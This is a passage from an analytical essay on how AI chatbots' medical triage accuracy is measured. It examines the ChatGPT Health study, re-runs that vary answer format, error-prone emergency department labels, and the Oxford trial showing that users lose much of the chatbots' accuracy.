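*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports with the authors' replies. One reviewer noted that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variants barely change its answers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed. The same reviewer noted that the original emergencies covered only two conditions. In response, the authors added that the misses were concentrated in conditions whose urgency depends on how the illness is developing, and that other such conditions remained untested. But the abstract still gives an under-triage rate of 52% for "gold-standard emergencies", which exclude the four textbook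 emergencies.

Another reviewer thought the original title was too broad because it referred to consumer AI in general. The revised title names only ChatGPT Health.

Two reviewers doubted that the prompts resembled what patients write, and one suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible and that consistent wording let them isolate the effect of each change. They had not tried any other prompt. They acknowledged that a forced choice might remove the qualifications the chatbot would normally add.

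They also argued that the test was, if anything, too easy. In a revised draft, they wrote that their error rates were probably a "lower bound", because a chatbot that misses half of emergencies when given clean information is unlikely to do better with a real patient's incomplete account. The published paper still makes the second point, about incomplete accounts, according to Healthcare Brew.

This is plausible as far as missing facts go. A patient who forgets to mention the inhaler gives the chatbot less reason to worry. But there are several reasons why 52% isn't a lower bound:

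- It depends on which emergencies the team chose. A set with more strokes and fewer asthma attacks would have given a lower rate.
- Fuller information didn't make the emergencies easier. The chatbot missed ketoacidosis five times with the laboratory results and never without them, perhaps because some of the results were reassuringly normal.
- The prompt ruled out follow-up questions, which could recover facts that a real patient had left out.

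In the same reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the size and even the direction of the difference would need direct testing.

### The first re-run: does a forced letter cause the misses?

A team at Macquarie University in Sydney tested whether the format had caused the errors. The team included Enrico Coiera, who had criticised Babylon's test in 2018. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that support different conclusions.

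The first study used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered them in two ways. In one, the prompt imposed rules like Mount Sinai's and required the models to answer with a letter. In the other, the models replied freely to an ordinary patient's message, and two language models then converted the replies into letters. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them.

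The team then changed only the answer format for an asthma case. Each model answered 25 times in each format.

| Model | Chose emergency care by letter | Recommended it in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In the new asthma case, the format accounted for almost all of the difference in results for three of the models. But when the team gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of Mount Sinai's original asthma message without objective data, it chose emergency care every time, even though that prompt also required it to answer with a letter. A forced choice can therefore cause misses, but whether it does depends on the model and the case.

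The new ketoacidosis case was also much easier to recognise than Mount Sinai's. The patient had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and breathing rapidly, and had fruity-smelling breath. All five models got it right every time, but that is little evidence of how they would handle the early, mild case that ChatGPT Health sometimes missed.

### The second re-run: free text does worse

The second study used Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes without the added reassurance or obstacles to care. Six models answered them in four formats. For two of the formats, a language model reworded the vignettes as a patient might, keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

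| Message | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In the second study, the models did worst when they received a natural message and could answer freely, which is the closest of the four formats to ordinary use. An earlier version of the paper, based only on the first study, was titled "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". Fraile Navarro and colleagues afterwards changed "not" to "not only" and "drives" to "shapes", and said their earlier claim that natural conversation rescues triage did not hold in general.

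With Mount Sinai's exact prompt, the models missed emergencies only in the asthma vignette without objective data, in eight of 12 attempts. They recommended emergency care every time for the asthma patient with raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health had told that patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, so the prompt did not make that failure inevitable.

The 17% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the 52% includes all 16 variants of each vignette. On the four unaltered vignettes alone, ChatGPT Health missed one, or 25%. Even that figure is partly luck, because it got only one of the 16 variants of the asthma vignette without objective data right, and that happened to be the unaltered one.

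Testing only the unaltered vignettes may also have made the other models look better than they are. In the first study, Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette that omitted objective data. It chose emergency care in all eight variants without a relative's reassurance, but in only one of the eight with it. The reassurance had a large effect on this model in a clear emergency, although Mount Sinai had found no such effect on ChatGPT Health.

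### "Be seen today, and go to the emergency room if..."

When messages were in the patient's wording, under-triage was 50% for free-text answers and 21% for letter answers to the same message. The free-text replies rarely just told the patient to wait. For the patient with possible ketoacidosis, a typical reply said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't take them.

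Two language models sorted these replies into the four levels, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. "Be seen today" is more urgent than level C, which starts at 24 hours, but less urgent than "go to the ER now". The scale has no level between those two, so the graders often chose C, and the reply counted as a missed emergency.

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss recommended care on the same day. If the graders had treated same-day care as equivalent to emergency care, under-triage would have been 0% instead of 50%. Kopka and Feufel tried to address this problem by analysing "see a doctor today" both ways. Reporting both figures would have shown how much of the 50% came from the scale.

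Conditional advice can send a patient to the right place for care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give the example of advice to go to the emergency department if glucose is above 250 or ketones are moderate. In the version with laboratory results, the ketoacidosis patient's glucose is 320, so following that advice would take them to the emergency department. A tester could score such replies by applying the conditions to the patient's case and working out where the patient would end up.

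But conditional advice can be less safe than a direct instruction, because the patient has to read to the end, take the measurement correctly and act on the result. For the asthma patient, replies typically recommended urgent care or the emergency department within hours, and someone might reasonably choose an urgent care clinic that can't treat severe asthma.

Using a keyword search, the team estimated that 60% of all free-text replies made advice to seek more urgent care conditional on missing information, and that 37% asked the patient a question. In ordinary use the patient could answer and the advice might change, but the test scored the first reply as if it were final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore propose tests in which the patient's answers to likely questions are written in advance. Babylon's role-play scripts worked in much the same way.

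### Is the asthma patient really an emergency?

A physician with emergency department experience, who also co-authored the re-run, checked 24 of the free-text replies, many of them chosen because the two graders disagreed. The physician rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. Two of them answered the disputed asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, and the physician considered "within 24–48 hours" both an accurate reading of the advice and an appropriate recommendation.

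The physician also disagreed that emergency care was the only defensible label for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times. If C had been acceptable for the asthma vignettes, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses would have counted as correct. The other five all came from one ketoacidosis vignette.

The objection is strongest for the asthma vignette without objective data. Mount Sinai's team cites raised carbon dioxide, low peak flow and low oxygen to justify the emergency label. This shorter vignette leaves out all three but keeps the same label, so ChatGPT Health's 15 misses there may reflect a problem with the label more than an error by the chatbot.

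The emergency label seems more convincing for the fuller vignette. Three physicians chose it using asthma guidelines, against the opinion of one. The 13 misses on that vignette are the best evidence in the study that ChatGPT Health gave dangerous advice, although they all come from a single patient.

### What the re-run cannot settle

The Macquarie team could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. Instead, it tested general models through their programming interfaces, without the instructions and other settings that OpenAI builds into its product. Such instructions can affect scores a lot. Telling the models to reason like a frontline clinician and choose from a fixed list, rather than just give a letter, raised GPT-5.3 Instant's score from 86.7% to 90.0% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81.7% to 66.7%.

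The models also wrote a new answer for each format. If a model chose the letter for emergency care but recommended a same-day appointment in free text, the format might have changed its advice, or the two answers might have meant much the same thing. A tester would have to score the same reply in several ways to separate these explanations. The re-run shows that the measured error rate depends on the format, but it doesn't show that the original errors were harmless.

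Clustering is a problem here too, because the main statistical tests treated each combination of model and vignette as independent even though the 60 vignettes came from 30 scenarios. This probably makes differences of a few points look more certain than they are.

A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the format's effect in three smaller models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Internal signals linked to medical content responded similarly to the patient's description whether the model had to choose a letter or answer in free text. These signals were inactive just before the model chose a letter, which suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. The format's effect on accuracy again varied in direction. With the patient's wording, free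 text improved accuracy by about 17 points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 points in a larger model from the same family.

Chatbots can have a low miss rate even when they must answer with a letter. Those in the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues also had to choose from A to D, and they missed only 5.5% of emergencies.

### OpenAI's response and later versions

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. The re-run partly supports this objection, since many free-text replies asked for more information. A published miss rate for complete conversations would make the objection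 more persuasive.

The company also said only a limited number of people had access and it was still improving the tool before a wider release. Mount Sinai, by contrast, says about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day. That figure probably refers to everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

OpenAI has since changed the underlying models. Mount Sinai's log lists a version of GPT-5-mini, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that free users of the health feature get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol. The January results therefore describe an outdated version. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, partly to identify where the chatbot should urge people more directly to seek care. This work may well have reduced the problem, but the number of reviews doesn't show how many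 emergencies the newer versions miss.

A later test offers some indirect evidence, though it used the general chatbot rather than the health feature. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases (8%), compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. If the 50 cases were independent, the exact 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5 would be about 2% to 19%.

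## Emergency department records: when the label is a colleague's decision

The 52% failure rate for ChatGPT Health came from four vignettes. A busy emergency department labels more cases than that in a morning, because a nurse or doctor assigns and records a triage level for each arriving patient. Researchers who use these levels as reference labels get thousands of cases without a panel, but usually nobody has checked the labels.

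### How a level gets into the record

Many of these records use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. More than 70% of American emergency departments used it, according to Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. To test language models on the scale, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, condensed it into four steps:

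1. A patient who needs a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing, is level 1.
2. A patient who could get worse quickly, is confused, or is in severe pain or distress is level 2.
3. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use. None means level 5 and one means level 4. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, and an X-ray or an injection counts as another.
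4. A patient who needs two or more is level 3, unless their vital signs are in a danger zone, which moves them up to level 2. For adults, the zone is a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%.

A man with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4. If the nurse expects him to need a painkilling injection too, he is level 3, although his ankle is no worse. The lower levels therefore depend partly on how a department usually treats people, which a system trained elsewhere can't have learned.

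### 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used the records of every visit to a Greek university hospital's emergency department between June 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-five emergency physicians had triaged the patients on arrival, asking a senior colleague when unsure. The team turned the records into short English vignettes and asked seven language models to assign an ESI level and a clinic, and to predict whether the patient would need admission.

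The weighted kappas below use squared distances, and the last column is calculated from the published case counts.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as physician | Average shift towards urgency, in levels | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 7.6% |
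| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 | 3.8% |

The abstract gives DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 a joint kappa of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7%. In the detailed results, that kappa is DeepSeek's alone, and no model reaches 61.7% accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy of 59.4% excludes its unusable answers. Counting them all as wrong would lower it to about 54%, though some may have had an acceptable triage level and only an invalid clinic name.

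An accuracy near 60% may be less impressive than it sounds. In the American hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, staff put 61.4% of patients at level 3, so a program that always answered "3" would have matched them that often, with a kappa of 0. DeepSeek's kappa was above 0, so it did more than pick the most common level. But Nedos and colleagues don't give Thessaloniki's case mix, so it is hard to say how close a program that always picked that level would have come to DeepSeek's 59.4%.

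For a decision about safety, the most useful figure would be how many level 1 and 2 patients each model rated as less urgent. The study reports only the average shift, and a model that overrates urgency on average can still miss emergencies. One result from the choice of clinic hints at a problem. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing clinics, scored 0.185 out of 1 for the shock room, which is for patients in immediate danger, on a measure that combines missed patients and false alarms.

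### What does agreement with a physician show?

Clinicians agree with each other more than these models agreed with the physicians. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss triage nurses rated 30 written cases, and their agreement was 0.78 on a coefficient similar to kappa. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between nurses and an expert physician. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis of triage scales for children, reports agreement of 0.75 between nurses.

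The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Nurses who rate written cases all have the same facts, whereas the Thessaloniki physicians had seen the patients and the models had only the notes. A physician may choose level 2 because a patient looks grey and sweaty but write down only "abdominal pain".

The notes can also reveal the label. The physicians mostly left out vital signs when a patient was clearly not very ill, so a missing blood pressure suggests low urgency. A system trained on such records could learn to use this clue and score higher without being any better at triage.

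Agreement also doesn't show which was right when the system and staff differ, or whether both were wrong when they match. That depends on how often staff record the wrong level.

### How often is the recorded level wrong?

The largest study of this question, by Sax and colleagues, covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in California from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules that compare the recorded triage level with what the patient later needed. For example, a level 3 patient who later received a critical treatment counts as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counts as over-triaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the rules' classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

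By these rules, staff chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They under-triaged 3.3% of all patients and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is this low only because critically ill patients are rare. Staff had assigned level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of the patients who received a critical treatment. The others included stroke patients assigned level 4 and patients in septic shock assigned level 3.

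The 32.2% probably overstates how often staff made a mistake, because the rules use hindsight. A nurse has to predict in a few minutes what a doctor will order, and some patients get worse after triage. In a separate count of only "meaningful" errors, such as a level 3 patient who used no resources, Sax and colleagues found them in about 8% of visits. Earlier studies found error rates from 12% to 45%, depending on the definition. All these figures are for older versions of the ESI, which a fifth version replaced in 2023.

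### The ceiling on a perfect system

If a share q of the recorded levels is wrong, a system that always gives the right level will match the record only when the record is right, so it will score 1 − q. With Kaiser's figures, that system would score between 68% and 92%.

A system that copies the staff can score higher. Let r be the share of correctly labelled cases in which the system gives the same level. Among the wrongly labelled cases, let c be the share in which it repeats the error and d the share in which it gives the right level instead. Then:

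agreement with the record = (1 − q)r + qc

true accuracy = (1 − q)r + qd

The two differ by q(c − d), so the score is too high for any system that repeats the staff's errors more often than it corrects them. The table uses q = 32% and four invented systems.

| System | r | Errors repeated (c) | Errors corrected (d) | Agreement with record | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
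| Exact copy of staff | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Mostly imitates staff | 90% | 80% | 10% | 87% | 64% |
| Mostly judges for itself | 90% | 20% | 70% | 68% | 84% |

A hospital that chose between the last two by their agreement with its records would buy the worse one.

The same formulas show that DeepSeek's true accuracy could be far from its score of 59.4%. If 32% of the Thessaloniki labels were wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 91%, and if 8% were wrong, from 51% to 67%. The physicians there had ESI training every year, so their error rate may have been lower than Kaiser's, but nobody measured it.

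The problem is worst for patients who need critical treatment. Of 1,000 such patients, staff as accurate as Kaiser's would put about 659 at level 1 or 2 and 341 at less urgent levels. Judged against those labels, a system that recognised all 1,000 would be marked as making 341 over-triage errors, while one that missed the same 341 patients as the staff would get a perfect score.

Training a model on emergency department records makes it more likely to copy the staff's decisions. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small language model on 117,247 records from a children's hospital, using the triage levels nurses had assigned as the correct answers, and tested it on 353 records from the same hospital. It matched the nurses more often than GPT-4o did, but this test can't show whether it is better at triage or has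 learned that hospital's habits. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their aim as reproducing routine decisions. They also cite a multicentre study in which staff gave only 34.1% of children the correct level. If the nurses at this hospital were right equally often, a perfect system would match them about a third of the time.

A panel could fix much of this by relabelling a few hundred of the records. The sample should include cases where the system and the record agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every error they share.

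### Labels from what happened next

Testers can also avoid relying on a colleague's opinion by using the patient's outcome. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, name short-term death and admission to intensive care as the usual standards. Both are rare, so they are almost no help in testing whether a system can distinguish level 3 from level 5.

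Treatment can also change the outcome. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home the same evening. If the label is based on admission, that visit would count as minor.

Even carefully written rules can go wrong in this way. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the Kaiser rules to 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a torn aorta or a major type of heart attack. When two physicians checked 50 of the records, they agreed with more than 95% of the rules' "under-triaged" and "correct" labels, but with fewer than half of the "over-triaged" ones. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some of the heart attacks, so those patients passed through the department at level 1 without receiving critical treatment there, and the rules classified them as over-triaged.

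The recorded level can affect the outcome too. In the same study, under-triaged patients with a bleed around the brain waited about 33 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure medication. A doctor who sees an urgent level such as "level 2" may order more tests, which then seem to confirm the level.

Admission is a weaker label than death or intensive care because it is also a colleague's decision. Doctors' admission rates can differ twofold, as Sax and colleagues noted in 2023, and a doctor with no free beds may send home someone they would have admitted on a quieter night. In the Thessaloniki study, Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25%. The study had no follow-up, so if a patient went home and collapsed the next day, a model that had predicted "no admission" was still scored as correct.

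Some patients have no recorded outcome. The 2023 Kaiser study excluded people who left before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have left because a low triage level had kept them waiting.

Deaths can mislead in the opposite direction. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three triage systems in which 12.4% of the least urgent patients under a Dutch system died in hospital, compared with 0.8% under the ESI. The researchers who made the comparison took this as a sign that the ESI carries a lower risk of under-triage. They may be right, but a patient with advanced cancer can arrive with no urgent problem, be triaged correctly, and die on a ward two weeks later.

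Outcomes seem more useful for finding suspicious labels than for replacing them. If a patient labelled level 4 was in intensive care three hours later, a panel should review the case.

### What a finished record leaves out

When a patient says "my stomach hurts", the triage nurse has to decide what to ask next. By the time there is a record, the nurse has already worked out which facts matter, so a system that reads the record benefits from that work.

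Srirag and colleagues measured how much this helps. They used language models to turn each of 425 records from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits, into a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Six models then gave an ESI level at five points, first after the four opening turns, which cover the main complaint, and last after the whole conversation. In a separate test on 50 of the conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to answer. All figures are weighted kappas for agreement with the recorded level.

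| | Finished record | Opening turns | Whole conversation | Chose when to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Three clinicians | – | – | – | 0.89–0.94 |

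The models did no better after the whole conversation than after the opening complaint, and the two Qwen models did clearly worse. Deleting the opening turns often changed the models' scores, but deleting a stretch from the middle hardly did. The models could identify warning signs in the later turns when asked to, so they seem to have detected these signs without using them to choose a triage level. Reasoning at length before answering did not close the gap. The clinicians tended to wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level.

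The clinicians matched the labels almost perfectly using the same text, so wrong labels can't explain the models' low scores here. Their agreement is well above the 0.70 to 0.78 that is usual between colleagues, which is surprising, especially since the three had between three months and two years of emergency experience. Part of the reason may be that the set had roughly equal numbers of patients at each level. Extreme cases are easier to tell apart, and a wide spread of levels tends to raise kappa.

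The artificial conversations may also have been unusually hard for the models. On 50 conversations that experienced emergency clinicians wrote themselves, the models reached 0.48 to 0.63 by the end. Tests on finished records probably overstate how well models would triage at a nurse's desk, but by how much is uncertain until someone can repeat the test on real conversations.

### Severe misses and stated confidence

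In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) used the same database to test two skills separately. In one experiment, 11 models questioned a simulated patient for up to ten rounds. In the other, they all read the same finished conversations and predicted the recorded ESI level. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Patient's facts uncovered | Weighted kappa | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
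| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |

Of the 11 models, GLM-4.7-Flash uncovered the most facts but was the worst at choosing a triage level. A test on finished records would show its poor choice of levels but not its skill at uncovering facts, while it would look excellent if tested only on its questions.

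The under-triage rates are high partly because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many urgent patients. About 48% of the cases had a recorded level of 1 or 2, compared with 18% in Kaiser's departments. A miss of one level counts the same in these rates as a miss of three. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer misses of two or more levels than several of the open models.

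Zhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at severe under-triage, which they define as choosing level 4 or 5 for a patient recorded at level 1 or 2. MedGemma never did this, but only because it never chose level 4 or 5 for any patient.

Each model also gave a probability for every level, and the researchers treated the highest one as its confidence. Most models with enough severe misses to compare were about as confident in those misses as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe misses. A hospital using either model might catch some of these errors by sending low-confidence answers to a nurse, although a difference in averages doesn't show how many. With most of the other models, this rule would probably miss the worst errors, as with the chatbots in the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues.

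## The Oxford trial: the same cases with people in the loop

Someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms has to decide what to type and what to do about the reply. Tests on vignettes and hospital records leave out both steps. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) included them by giving medical scenarios to members of the public. The 2025 preprint of this Oxford-led study was called "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions".

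### Ten scenarios and four groups

The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most controls searched the web. Doctors had written ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action in advance, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

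The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from the study with results for each model from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and for the control group from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
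| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The models tested alone outperformed their users by about 60 percentage points at identifying conditions, but by only about 12 at choosing the right level of care, which matters more for triage. The models' own triage was also poor. If every user had received and followed the advice the models gave when tested alone, users would have beaten the control group on level of care by only about 13 points.

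In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". The results support this for naming conditions, which the control group did clearly better. Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the controls, so the trial found no gain or loss of accuracy on that task. Accuracy counts under-triage and over-triage alike as errors, so the similar scores don't show that the groups were equally safe.

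### Where the right answer got lost

The models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, heise reports. Performance therefore fell from 95% when researchers pasted in the case to roughly 70% when participants described it, and then to under 35% when participants gave their own final answers. The second drop was probably larger.

The researchers read about 30 conversations closely to find out what had gone wrong. In one, a participant left out details about where the pain was, and Command R+ missed gallstones. In two others, participants described the same haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, but the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Mentioning that a headache had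 started "suddenly", or that the patient had just returned from Saudi Arabia, could also change the answer dramatically.

Some of this sensitivity is medically reasonable. A sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic warning sign of a haemorrhage, so a doctor would react to those words too. But a doctor who heard only "terrible" would ask how quickly the pain came on. Bean's team concludes that a chatbot for the public "would need to be proactive in managing and requesting information".

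The models' replies also often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average, and participants took up about 1.33, of which only a third were correct.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the scores the models achieved alone were somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. Her criticism of the 95% figure is fair, but it applies equally to every test that uses a complete vignette as the prompt.

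A simple formula shows why a better model may not help its users much. Let a be the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends the right level of care, f the share of those users who then choose it, and g the share of the remaining users who choose the right level anyway:

users' accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × g

If a is 90%, f is 60% and g is 30%, the users' accuracy is 57%. Raising the accuracy of the chatbot's advice from 90% to 95% would add only 1.5 points, whereas raising the share of users who follow good advice from 60% to 80% would add 18.

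The kind of tool also seems to matter. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which laypeople chose a level of care before and after using a tool. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a symptom checker but stayed at about 55% with a language model. A symptom checker asks the questions itself and usually ends with one recommendation, which may reduce both losses. However, the researchers chose a high-performing symptom checker, so users of an average one might gain less. In interviews, users said they let the technology gather and analyse information but put it together and made the final decision themselves.

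### Simulated users did better than real ones

Bean's team also had language models play the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones and didn't reflect how people behaved, so they failed to predict where the conversations would go wrong. Scores on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, were also a poor guide. The team compared them with the participants' scores for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The MedQA score was higher in 26 of them, and in some it was above 80% while the participants scored below 20%.

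One likely reason is that simulated users are too cooperative. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites evidence that this can inflate a system's score.

Checking a simulator's averages may not reveal such problems. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which measures depression. The simulated patients answered the individual questions differently, but the distribution of total scores didn't show this. A simulated triage patient could similarly have a realistic number of symptoms but describe them in a combination or order that real patients seldom use.

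These findings make a good result from a test like Verily's less convincing. Verily's simulated patient held back some facts until the assistant asked, so the test covered part of the first loss in the Oxford trial. But it couldn't measure the second loss, because Verily scored the assistant's recommendation and nobody had to read it and decide what to do.

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults cheaply. If a chatbot misses a heart attack with a cooperative simulated patient, the developer should fix that however real users behave. Before using simulated users to predict an error rate, a developer would have to show that they produce similar results to real users on the same cases. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing triage chatbots, draws on work with organisations that already run such chatbots to base its simulated users on the people they serve. That should make the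 simulated users more realistic, but their results still need to be compared with those of real users.

### Has the gap closed?

The participants were not ill, which may have biased the results in either direction. Someone in real pain can describe it without checking a script and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be too frightened or unwell to do so. The trial also used only ten scenarios, and extra participants can't make up for that, just as extra variants can't make up for a shortage of cases in Mount Sinai's test.

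The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are also several generations behind current systems, and the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Like the Macquarie team, the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces instead of testing finished products.

The trial team responds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But a test without human users, like Mount Sinai's, can show that a newer model still makes mistakes, but not whether people still misunderstand its advice.

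No repeat of the Oxford trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so whether the gap has closed is unknown. Bean's team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time. A separate trial listed by Syfrah asks laypeople to judge a vignette, look it up with either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and revise their answers.

The best recent evidence covers only the start of the conversation. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message and become more worrying later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In July 2026 the team ran each case once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then repeated the runs with a general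 instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient at once about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
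| Corrected an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

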